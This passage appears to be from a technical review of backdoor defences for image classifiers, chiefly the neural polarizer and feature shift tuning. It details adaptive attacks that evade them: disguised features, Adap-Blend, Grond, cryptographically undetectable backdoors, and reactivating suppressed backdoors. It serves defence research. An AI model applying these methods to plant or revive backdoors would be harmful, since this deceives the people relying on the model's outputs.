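Only a single-pixel patch is certain to stay within the bound. Whether a larger patch does depends on the image underneath. A white 3×3 square on a plain grey corner exceeds the bound if the corner's values are below about 0.42, so the same trigger can satisfy the assumption on one photograph and violate it on another. The same problem arises on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger. Zhu and colleagues doubled the bound to 6 for that dataset, but they also doubled the sides of the square, so it can change an image by as much as 10.4.

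These figures depend on the scale of the pixel values. The polarizer's documentation, BackdoorBench's *defense.npd*, lists a setting for the bound and a choice of three ways to measure length, but it doesn't give the scale. Image-classification code often subtracts an average from the pixel values and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the bound of 3 applies after that step, it corresponds to about 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1, and even a one-pixel patch can exceed it. The bound would then no longer include the whole per-pixel test, but it would also cover far fewer triggers. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of length 3 would be too faint to be a plausible training setting. The 3×3 patch can therefore exceed the bound on either plausible scale.

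The shape of the change matters as well as its length. In Zhu and colleagues' update rule, the search starts at the clean image and moves every value by 0.1 per step. After five steps, no value can have moved by more than 0.5, but a white square on a black corner changes 27 values by 1 and leaves the rest alone. Raising the bound wouldn't add such squares to the training. Similarly, according to Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training that uses only perturbations with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways.

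The guarantee doesn't cover a large patch that exceeds the bound, but the filter may still work against it, as it did against the white square and the blended trigger. The filter acts on internal features, and a long change to the pixels may produce much the same features as a short one. Conversely, a trigger shorter than 3 might survive if the five-step search never finds anything like it.

If a defender keeps raising the bound to cover more triggers, it will eventually allow perturbations large enough to turn a picture of a dog into a convincing picture of a cat, and the training would still require the label "dog".

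### The estimated target label

The 2023 polarizer trains on perturbations that push each image towards the class the network ranks second. This works best when the attacker's target class often ranks second. An attacker who has read the paper could choose a target class that rarely ranks second, or train the network to give the target class a low score on clean images.

Making every class a target is another way to vary the label, and Zhu and colleagues tested this with four more attacks on CIFAR-10:

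| Attack | ASR after polarizer, one target (%) | ASR after polarizer, every class a target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.41 | 6.24 |
| Input-Aware | 0.11 | 2.10 |
| LF | 0.21 | 4.88 |
| SSBA | 2.77 | 1.29 |

Three of the four backdoors survived somewhat better, but none survived well. The comparison is between different backdoored networks, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

The system selects a class-conditional filter by treating the unfiltered network's prediction as the attacker's target. This is safe if the prediction is the real target, but an attacker could try planting two triggers, a strong one for a decoy label and a weaker one for the label they want. The unfiltered network would classify an image with both triggers as the decoy. The system would then select the filter trained against the decoy, which might remove the strong trigger's features and leave the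 weaker trigger's intact. This might not work, since the filters could overlap enough to block both. A defender who compares the labels with and without the filter would also notice the change from the decoy to the real target. None of the ten attacks in the 2025 paper uses two triggers in this way.

### Separable features

The polarizer needs the trigger's features to differ from ordinary ones at the layer where the defender inserts it, and for standard attacks they do. Zhu and colleagues computed the main direction of the internal features for clean images and for triggered ones. After filtering, the triggered images' features lined up strongly with the clean direction and only weakly with the backdoor direction, while the clean images' features barely changed.

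The attackers in most of those tests had not tried to make the two kinds of features alike. Suppose one did, and a triggered stop sign produced exactly the same features at the insertion point as a real speed-limit sign. Any filter there, linear or not, would receive the same input in both cases and give the same output. It would have to let the trigger through or cause the real speed-limit sign to be misclassified. In CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, misclassifying the whole target class would lower clean accuracy by up to ten points.

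An attacker could also erase an image's original content from its features. If a dog image and a ship image produce the same features once the trigger is added, a filter might stop both from being classified as the target label, but it can't return both to their true classes. The theorem that a filter exists assumes this doesn't happen.

A real attacker would probably achieve only a partial match, not an exact one. There is some evidence that a partial match isn't enough to defeat the filter. Adap-Blend tries to make poisoned images harder to separate by their features, and the 2023 polarizer still cut its attack success rate on traffic signs to 2.34%. But Adap-Blend works by poisoning the data. An attacker who runs the training can do more, such as adding a loss that penalises any difference between the features of triggered images and those of real target-class images. This attacker doesn't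 know where the defender will insert the filter, but there are few good places, since the polarizer works well only in the last few layers.

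## Attackers who prepare the backdoor for the defence

An attacker who expects a purification layer can prepare for it while planting the backdoor, before the defender has trained the layer. Researchers have published several ways to prepare for other defences, such as training the network so that triggered images produce ordinary-looking features, poisoning very few images, and spreading the backdoor over many neurons. Nobody appears to have published a backdoor built to survive a neural polarizer. In the closest test, from 2023, the attacker adversarially trained the network before releasing it, so the evidence about a better-prepared attacker is mostly indirect.

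### Making triggered features look ordinary

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, built an attack that comes close to giving triggered images the same features as real target-class images. Their attacker runs the training and adds a second network, a discriminator, which receives the classifier's internal features and guesses whether the image carried the trigger. Let H(x) be the features of image x, D the discriminator's guess, and B(x) 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one. The two networks train against each other:

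- The discriminator minimises L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)), its own error.
- The classifier minimises L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)), where y is the target label if x carries the trigger.

The minus sign rewards the classifier for producing features that the discriminator misclassifies, and λ sets the weight of this reward relative to correct labels. The classifier must still assign triggered images to the target label, so their features can most easily match those of clean images from the target class.

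Tan and Shokri put a white 4×4 square on 5% of the training images and tested two defences that clean up a poisoned dataset. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both compare the features of training images within each class, delete the images that stand out, and train a new network on the rest. These are the attack success rates (ASR) of the new networks:

| Network and dataset | Spectral signatures, ordinary → hidden backdoor (%) | Activation clustering, ordinary → hidden backdoor (%) |
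|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 → 97.3 | 1.7 → 76.4 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0 → 89.9 | 0.0 → 91.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 → 97.3 | 1.9 → 96.2 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3 → 90.3 | 1.1 → 74.3 |

Spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the dataset when the backdoor was ordinary, but between 46.9% and 68.5% when it was hidden.

The third defence was pruning, which deletes the neurons whose average activity differs most between clean and triggered images. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the real trigger, a generous assumption. On CIFAR-10, pruning removed the hidden backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to about 20%. To resist pruning, the attacker had to train with the discriminator for 1,000 epochs, whereas 30 were enough against the other two defences.

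A second version of the attack needs less computation and targets only pruning. The attacker first runs the pruning defence on a private copy of the network to find the backdoor neurons, then retrains the network so that those neurons produce the same signals at a tiny fraction of their original strength. The difference that pruning measures shrinks by the same factor, so the defence deletes useful neurons first. On traffic signs, pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor while lowering accuracy by about eight points. When pruning was applied to the prepared network, accuracy collapsed and ASR rose.

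The dataset results are weak evidence about purification layers, because in those tests the defender discarded the attacker's network and trained a new one, which learned the backdoor from the remaining poisoned images. A defender who uses a polarizer keeps the attacker's weights, including any effects of training with the discriminator, so this attacker should do better against it. However, Tan and Shokri made the features of triggered and clean images alike at one layer, typically the last one before the output. The 2023 polarizer sits before the second-to-last convolutional layer, where those features may still differ. An attacker could attach the discriminator there instead, or attach several.

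### Hiding a backdoor with poisoned data alone

Many attackers can't run the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether such an attacker could still keep the features of triggered and clean images from separating by choosing the poisoned images carefully. They reasoned that the features separate because the network learns the trigger as a shortcut, with a very strong signal for it, and ignores everything else in the image. Their attack therefore makes the shortcut unreliable.

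Adap-Blend, the version in the polarizer tests, does this in two ways:

1. It adds the trigger to 300 images but relabels only half of them. The other 150 keep their true labels, so the network can't fit the training data by treating the trigger alone as proof of the target label.
2. It weakens the trigger during training. The attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each image at 15% strength. When using the backdoor, the attacker blends in the whole picture at 20%.

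The stronger trigger at the time of use makes up for some of the success that the correctly labelled images cost. Adap-Patch applies the same idea to small patches. Each poisoned image gets one of four faint patches, and the attacker later uses two of them at full strength. Qi and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 against four defences that look for separate clusters of features, delete the suspicious images and retrain:

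| Defence | ASR, ordinary blended trigger (%) | ASR, Adap-Blend (%) | ASR, Adap-Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 58.6 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 87.8 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 87.8 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 5.7 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

With only 150 poisoned images, the ordinary blended trigger already got past three of the four defences (first column). The adaptive design made a large difference only against SPECTRE, the strongest defence, which found 96.4% of the ordinary poisoned images but only 6.9% of Adap-Blend's.

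Both parts of the design were necessary against SPECTRE. ASR after the defence was 9.1% without the correctly labelled images and 32.5% without the weakened and varied triggers. Without those triggers, ASR was only 52.1% even before the defence. Using more correctly labelled images hides the backdoor better but also weakens it. With 450 images, ASR before any defence was 56.5%.

The attack became much easier to detect when the number of relabelled images grew to about 1,000. When Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to find the best linear boundary between triggered and clean features, the two groups were much closer than usual but still different. A linear filter might be able to use that difference.

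### Feature shift tuning and the polarizers against Adap-Blend

Later defences removed Adap-Blend easily. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends mostly on the poisoning rate. When the attacker had poisoned 10% or more of CIFAR-10 with any of three common attacks, retraining just the final classification layer on clean images cut ASR below 5%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same treatment left ASR at 100% for the BadNets patch and 98.98% for the blended trigger. Triggered images had clearly separate features in the heavily poisoned network, but were mixed in with the target class in the lightly poisoned one.

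Feature shift tuning (FST) therefore forces the features to change. The defender replaces the final layer's weights w with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean images to minimise

classification loss + α · ⟨w, w_orig⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_orig‖,

where w_orig is the attacker's version of that layer. The inner product is large when the new weights point the same way as the old ones, so the penalty pushes them apart and the earlier layers have to adapt. Fixing the length of w stops the training from lowering the penalty simply by making the weights enormous. The defender doesn't need triggered features to be separate at the start, which is the property that Adap-Blend attacks.

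FST cut Adap-Blend's ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on traffic signs. It did nearly as well against Adap-Patch, but more of that backdoor survived as the attacker added correctly labelled images, even though the backdoor was weaker to begin with. ASR after FST was 0.28% with 150 of these images, 2.21% with 300 and 5.42% with 450. Min and colleagues also wrote their own version of Tan and Shokri's attack, since no code was available. FST reduced its ASR to 0.73% or less in all six networks they tried. Those networks were about 88% to 90% accurate before the defence, compared with 94% or more for the Adap-Blend networks, so hiding the features this way left the attacker with a less accurate network, at least in this reconstruction.

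FST's results against the ordinary blended trigger vary a great deal between research groups. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, Min and colleagues report that FST cut the trigger's ASR to 3.07%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested FST against the same kind of trigger at the same rate and found an ASR of 100% afterwards. They used half as many clean images, but Min and colleagues found that FST worked with as few as 50. On traffic signs with 10% poisoning, Min and colleagues report an ASR of 0.00% for this trigger, while Zhu and colleagues report 77.26%. FST removed Adap-Blend, a version of the blended attack designed to be stealthy, more easily than the plain attack, and all three groups found that it nearly eliminated it. The remaining ASR was at most 1.39% in Min and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, 1.19% in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10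 test and 0.00% in Zhu and colleagues' traffic-sign test.

The polarizers did about as well. The 2023 version and the three class-conditional ones left Adap-Blend with an ASR of at most 4.52% on traffic signs. This is weak evidence for several reasons.

One limitation is that the test used the attack outside the conditions it was designed for. Zhu and colleagues set the poisoning rate to 10%, or about 3,900 images on the traffic-sign dataset. Qi and colleagues had used 150 relabelled images on CIFAR-10 and found that the disguise stopped working at around 1,000. Fine-pruning, one of the oldest defences in the comparison, cut the same backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.42%, lower than the 2023 polarizer's 2.34%. The class-conditional filter e-CNPD kept the average ASR between 3.25% and 4.09% at four lower poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, but that experiment's seven attacks did not include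 Adap-Blend.

Adap-Blend was also designed to fool defenders who search the training data for poisoned images, so the attacker weakens the trigger in those images. A purification layer processes the images that the attacker submits later, not the poisoned training images. The submitted images carry the full trigger picture at 20% strength, the same kind of trigger as in the ordinary blended attack that the polarizer usually blocks.

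An attacker who targeted the layer would train a polarizer on a private copy of the network, measure how often the trigger still works with the polarizer in place, and change the network's weights to make it work more often while keeping clean accuracy high. They would have to retrain the polarizer as the weights change, because each version of the network produces a different one. This is feasible because training a polarizer takes about a minute. Neither Adap-Blend nor Tan and Shokri's discriminator includes such a step.

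### Backdoors that survive changes to the weights

Other attackers prepare for a defender who will modify the network. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to make the backdoor work across a range of similar weights. They choose poisoned examples that remain effective even after the small change to the trained weights that weakens the attack most. Zhu and colleagues describe this method as a way to keep the poison effective under different retraining procedures, but they didn't test their filters against it.

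Robustness to weight changes is relevant to the polarizer even though the defender leaves the original weights alone. The polarizer and a convolution are both linear, so placing a polarizer directly before a convolution has the same effect as changing that convolution's weights, apart from small differences at the edges of the image. A backdoor that tolerates changes to that layer might therefore tolerate a polarizer. Whether it does would depend on how far training moves the polarizer from the identity and in which direction. A filter trained against perturbations is a much more targeted change than random noise.

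Xu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences and found that at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the network defeated every attack on CIFAR-10. They propose that this happens because the backdoors depend on a few neurons that react strongly to the trigger. For ten of the attacks, they deleted the neurons that responded most to the real trigger, and this removed the backdoor while accuracy stayed high.

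Their own attack, Grond, is meant to avoid leaving such neurons. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8/255. The attacker computes it with PGD on a separate clean network, looking for one pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class, and adds it to training images of that class without changing their labels. After every epoch, the attacker calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. Any channel whose limit is unusually high for its layer gets the layer's average weights instead:

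replace channel k if σ_k > mean(σ) + u · std(σ)

Here σ_k is the limit for channel k and u is a fixed threshold. Training then has to rebuild the backdoor without relying on those channels, and over many epochs the backdoor spreads across the network.

This is a rehearsal of a particular defence, CLP, which prunes channels by the same measure. It also helped against defences that the attacker hadn't rehearsed. The table gives ASRs on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning:

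| Defence | How it works | BadNets (%) | Adap-Blend (%) | Grond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 99.67 | 98.04 |
| CLP | Prunes channels that can amplify changes most | 49.02 | 99.62 | 87.89 |
| RNP | Makes the network unlearn and relearn clean data, then prunes neurons this exposes | 13.82 | 1.56 | 85.22 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes while reducing unusually large weights | 2.84 | 22.4 | 80.07 |
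| i-BAU | Retrains the network on adversarial perturbations | 76.02 | 37.31 | 93.92 |
| FST | Forces the features to shift | 13.10 | 1.19 | 99.92 |

The repeated pruning seems to be what protects the backdoor. On InceptionNeXt, a newer type of network, FT-SAM cut the ASR of the same trigger to 2.37% when the attacker had trained without the pruning step, but only to 92.02% with it. Xu and colleagues also tried the strongest possible pruning defence, one given the real trigger, and it couldn't remove Grond without damaging accuracy. Adding the pruning step to other attacks made BadNets and Adap-Blend considerably more resistant to one defence, but did little for WaNet and two other attacks with subtle triggers.

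Grond is the best evidence in this section that an attacker can prepare a backdoor for a broad range of defences. Xu and colleagues did not test it against either polarizer, and it isn't clear how it would fare. The defence in their table most similar to the polarizer is i-BAU, which also trains against adversarial perturbations and barely affected Grond. But i-BAU may have been working badly in these tests, since it left even BadNets at 76.02% in that table, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 4.48% in their setup.

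A polarizer might even work well against Grond's trigger. The trigger changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is well within the bound of 3 that the defender uses in training. It is also a PGD perturbation towards the target class, which is what the polarizer trains on. The defender's stand-ins might therefore resemble this trigger more closely than they resemble a white square.

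Because the trigger was made to push images towards a class, it may do so even in a network without a backdoor. Testing it on a clean model would show how much of Grond's success is due to the backdoor, but Xu and colleagues leave the benign network's ASR blank in the table that compares it with Grond under noise. After FT-SAM removed the backdoor from InceptionNeXt, the ASR was 2.37%, which suggests that the trigger does little by itself in at least that network.

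### Undetectable backdoors

Experiments can't show how well a perfectly prepared attacker might do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove two results about what a defender with limited computing power can detect.

The first applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that some of its digits form a valid signature, and the check then switches the output. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The backdoored classifier is therefore just as accurate as the original on any test the buyer could run. This guarantee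 covers only queries, so a buyer who reads the weights might notice the signature check, although they still couldn't forge a signature to trigger it.

This is a problem for any defence that searches for stand-ins. A polarizer's training uses PGD to find changes that lead to a wrong label, but PGD would never find a valid signature. It would find only adversarial perturbations that would fool the classifier even without the backdoor. The trained filter might still break the backdoor by accident, for instance by garbling the signal that carries the result of the signature check.

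The second result is about a buyer who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It holds for much simpler models, in which the first layer has random weights that never change and training adjusts only the output layer. In one version, random Fourier features, each feature is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

with gᵢ and bᵢ drawn at random. The attacker trains honestly on honest data but cheats when drawing the gᵢ. They choose a secret direction s and draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, so every feature changes sign:

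φᵢ(x + s) ≈ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + π) = −φᵢ(x)

A two-class model that takes the sign of a weighted sum of these features will now give the opposite answer. Telling the rigged gᵢ from honest ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A similar construction exists for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), based on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse hidden direction in noisy data.

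A linear filter placed after such features can't repair the model. Suppose the filtered score is c + s(x), where s(x) is a weighted sum of the features and c is a constant. The trigger changes the score to c − s(x). If c is zero or positive, any clean input with a negative score has s(x) < −c, so its triggered score is greater than 2c and therefore positive. The trigger flips every input in the negative class, whatever weights the filter uses. If c is negative, it flips every input in the positive class. The filter could avoid this only by giving all clean inputs the same label. The trigger here reuses the features that the classifier needs, so it leaves no extra feature for a filter to cancel.

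Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can persist through gradient descent. They replace a network that has a yes-or-no output with three identical copies that vote. A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight slightly. That change can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so every gradient is zero whatever loss the defender picks, and fine-tuning leaves the network unchanged. The same argument extends to a polarizer inserted across the copies. Each of its weights feeds a single channel in a single copy, so training would never move it from the identity. This is an extreme form of obfuscated gradients. Anyone who inspects the network's structure can easily spot it, and a defender could delete two of the copies and fine-tune the third.

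These proofs show that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify that an arbitrary network has no backdoor. A defence that must first find the trigger will sometimes fail to find one. The proofs don't cover the networks in the polarizer experiments, where training adjusts many convolutional layers at once and the attacker needs no cryptography.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

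A defender may not need to find the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor by relying on the pattern that the true labels follow, which the attacker does not control.

The simplest case is a true function f that is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To evaluate a suspicious model on an input x that may carry a trigger, the defender can do the following:

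1. Draw a random r.
2. Ask the model for its answers on x + r and on r, but never on x itself.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first.
4. Repeat with new values of r and take the most common result.

Both r and x + r are completely random on their own, so the attacker's choice of x doesn't affect the distribution of either query. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, including every input that carries the trigger, each subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time. With five repetitions, the chance that three or more are wrong is below one in 10,000, and the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor.

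Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, where the defender has to combine the model's answers in a way that a few bad ones can't distort. This method cleans up one input at a time. They also show how to remove every backdoor at once when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which roughly means that a few simple repeating patterns account for much of it. The defender uses the suspicious model to identify those patterns and builds a new model from them. Both methods only query the model, so it makes no difference how the attacker prepared the weights.

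The neural polarizer is also linear, but this doesn't give it the same guarantee. The proofs only hold if the true labels follow a known linear or polynomial rule, and image labels don't. If someone adds random noise to a photograph of a cat until only noise is left, no arithmetic on the model's answers will recover "cat".

The polarizer also works on features that the attacker's weights compute from the triggered image, so both the trigger and the weights can influence the result. In the self-correction method, the random r prevents this. Diffusion purifiers also add randomness, but they must keep enough of the submitted image for its content to be recognisable, which leaves the attacker some influence over the output.

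Finally, the attacker can choose the network's weights with the search that trains the polarizer in mind. A guarantee for a learned layer would need an assumption about images that plays the role of linearity and a proof that training finds a suitable filter whatever weights the attacker chose, but the theorems for the class-conditional filters provide neither.

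## Attackers who adjust the trigger after purification

If a purified model no longer responds to the original trigger, the attacker can look for a variant that works. A defence removes a backdoor if the purified model responds to triggered images like a model without one and is no easier to push to the target label. It only suppresses the backdoor if the original trigger fails but a slightly altered trigger, or a little retraining, brings the behaviour back. The attack success rate on the original trigger can be low in both cases.

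Several studies since 2024 conclude that most defences only suppress backdoors rather than remove them. The evidence is strong when attackers can retrain the purified model, but much weaker when they can only alter the trigger, because the same alterations often fool models that never had a backdoor.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu proposed a measure of how much of a backdoor remains in a purified model. It requires triggered images and three versions of the network: backdoored (A), purified (D) and clean (C).

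1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons that are most closely tied to the trigger. Record the activity of those same neurons in all three networks on the triggered images.
2. Score how closely the purified network's activity resembles the backdoored network's, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical features. Call the result S_DA. Do the same for the clean network to get S_CA.
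3. Rescale the similarity in each layer and average over all N layers:

BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean network. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.9 in the purified network and 0.4 in the clean network, that layer contributes (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83 to the BEC.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found purified models with an attack success rate near zero and a high backdoor existence coefficient, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant. The coefficient was especially high for models purified with feature shift tuning and lower for those purified with defences that resemble adversarial training.

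An attacker may be unable to use what remains of a backdoor even when the BEC is high, because neurons in the middle of the network may still respond to the trigger while later layers ignore them. A defender also can't compute the BEC, because doing so requires the real trigger and a clean version of the network.

### Three ways to alter the trigger

To find out whether the dormant backdoors were usable, Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for a small change δ to add to images that already carried the trigger. The same δ has to work on many images, so the attacker can prepare it once and reuse it. With x_Δ for a triggered image, T for the target label and s_k for the purified model's probability for class k, the attacker minimises

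Σ [−log s_T(x_Δ + δ) − λ log(1 − max_{k≠T} s_k(x_Δ + δ))], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label, and the second penalises a high probability for any other label. How the attacker solves this depends on their access:

- In the white-box attack, they have the purified model's weights and use PGD.
- In the query-based attack, they see only the model's output scores. They try random square-shaped changes to δ and keep those that lower the loss, with up to 10,000 queries per image.
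- In the transfer attack, they purify copies of the backdoored network themselves, find a δ that works on those copies and use it on the real model.

The experiments covered seven standard backdoor attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10. The white-box and query-based attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The transfer attack had a bound of 1 on the length of the whole change. The attacker used purified models from three of the defences to attack the other three. These are the average ASRs:

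| Defence | Original trigger (%) | White-box (%) | Query-based (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 | 99.16 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 | 99.51 |
| i-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 | 85.18 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 | – |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 | 80.55 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 | 70.33 |

NAD trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and SAU retrains it on adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored and the purified network. This section omits the transfer result for FT-SAM because the published column is identical to i-BAU's white-box column for all seven backdoors, which looks like a copying error.

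FST had seemed one of the best defences, but its average ASR rose from 2.40% to 96.49% in the white-box attack. The transfer results may worry a defender more, since that attacker needs neither the purified model's weights nor its scores. An attacker who adjusted the trigger using only the three weaker defences reached an ASR of 70.33% against FST and 80.55% against SAU.

The query-based attack was less reliable and sometimes did worse than the unaltered trigger. Against NAD, for example, the smooth LF trigger worked 75.47% of the time unaltered and 17.01% after the search. A sensible attacker would have kept the original, so the query-based averages somewhat understate what this attacker could achieve.

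A defender can try to disrupt the attack by adding random noise to every query. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this with four of the defences and describe it as a limitation of their attack. But noise at a strength of 0.05 lowered accuracy on clean images to about 68%, and the altered trigger still worked 65% of the time on average.

They also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After CleanCLIP, a defence made for such models, the average attack success rate was 26.84% with the original triggers and 80.46% in the white-box attack.

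### The same attack on clean models

To see how much of this success depends on a backdoor, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attacks on clean models for four combinations of network and dataset. The figures for purified models are averages over all the backdoors and defences:

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean → purified (%) | Query-based, clean → purified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 → 93.92 | 56.98 → 59.93 |
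| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 → 71.04 | 14.02 → 40.81 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33 → 67.14 | 50.87 → 61.81 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 → 85.15 | 43.60 → 51.04 |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack succeeded 85.00% of the time on clean models, so the backdoor can account for only about 9 points of its 93.92% success rate. The 96.49% rate against FST is 11.5 points above the rate on clean models, a much smaller difference than the rise from 2.40%.

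The gap may understate the backdoor's contribution, because the attack already succeeded on 85% of images in clean models, which left at most 15 percentage points for a backdoor to add. The attack failed less than half as often in purified models (6.08% of images) as in clean ones (15.00%). A smaller perturbation bound would give a clearer comparison, and Zhu, Liang and Wu found that success rates on purified models were much lower under small bounds.

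The gap also looks larger than it should because the averages for purified models include backdoors that the defences never suppressed, such as the four CIFAR-10 backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed and three that NAD left with ASRs between 47% and 76%. Without these two defences, the white-box average on CIFAR-10 drops to 92.18% and the query-based average to 58.47%, which is only 1.5 points above clean models. Models purified with SAU or FST were harder to attack through queries than clean models.

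i-BAU's white-box average of 84.77% is also no higher than the clean models' 85.00%, but a single backdoor is responsible. The altered Input-Aware trigger worked only 21.78% of the time against i-BAU, and the other six averaged 95.27%. The clean-model average might hide similar differences between triggers.

The Tiny ImageNet result is much better evidence that purification leaves something an attacker can use. The white-box ASR was 31 points higher on purified models than on clean ones, and the query-based ASR was nearly three times as high. The backdoor accounts for at most 44% of the white-box success and two-thirds of the query-based success. These are upper limits because the averages may again include backdoors that a defence had missed. The corresponding white-box limits are 21% for traffic signs, 19% for VGG19-BN and 9% for the main CIFAR-10 test.

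As a second argument that the backdoor matters, Zhu, Liang and Wu report that for most of the seven backdoors, the defences with a higher BEC also had a higher white-box ASR. But each correlation is based on only six defences, and the training method could plausibly explain it instead. i-BAU and SAU train against adversarial perturbations, which should make a network harder to fool with PGD whether or not a backdoor remains. If the same training also lowers BEC, then BEC and white-box ASR would fall together without one causing the other.

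### Retuning a purified model

Another way to look for remnants is to test how quickly the model relearns the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained purified models for five epochs on 1,000 images, very few of them poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they used five poisoned images for the BadNets patch, one for the blended trigger, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack whose poisoned images are correctly labeled. They used so few because ten BadNets images were enough to raise a clean model's ASR significantly.

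They also tested exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their true labels. No real defender could count on this, but it shows what thorough removal looks like. These are averages over the four attacks on ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data poisoned:

| Model | ASR before retuning (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
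| Clean model | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| i-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |

ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. In the table, a model purified with FST is indistinguishable from a clean model until the attacker retunes the trigger, after which the two differ by more than 90 points.

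This is far more convincing than the CIFAR-10 comparison for altered triggers, because the clean models barely responded to the same treatment. A handful of poisoned images can't train a backdoor into a clean network in five epochs, so the purified networks must have kept most of what the backdoor needs to work. The result for exact purification also shows that fine-tuning doesn't always leave a network vulnerable in this way.

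However, retuning requires write access to the model, and an attacker with that access could plant a new backdoor anyway. The test is therefore mainly useful as a diagnosis. The danger would be real if the model's owner kept training it on data the attacker could influence.

### Turning the weight change into an image change

Min and colleagues therefore looked for a version that works through the input. Their query-based reactivation attack trains a small network φ to produce a different perturbation for each image. The purified model should respond to the perturbed image as the retuned model responds to the original one:

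minimise E[KL(f_retuned(x), f_purified(x + εφ(x))) + α · CE(f_exact(x + εφ(x)), y)]

KL measures the difference between the two models' outputs, ε is 16/255 and y is the label. The second term penalises perturbations that fool the exactly purified model, which stands in for a clean one. It was added because the attack without it also fooled clean models.

With this term, the attack raised the ASR on triggered images by an average of 66.13 points across five defences, while its success on clean models stayed low. It also rarely caused images without the trigger to be classified as the target label. Min and colleagues conclude that the perturbations reproduce the change in weights that revives the backdoor, rather than acting as ordinary adversarial perturbations.

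This control is weaker than it looks, because the attack does badly on clean models partly as a result of being trained to. It might also be possible to tune a perturbation to fool one clean network but not another, so a pair of clean networks would have been a useful comparison. The low success on images without the trigger may also come from the training. The small network φ takes the whole image as input, so it could itself learn to recognise the trigger and add an adversarial pattern only when it is present.

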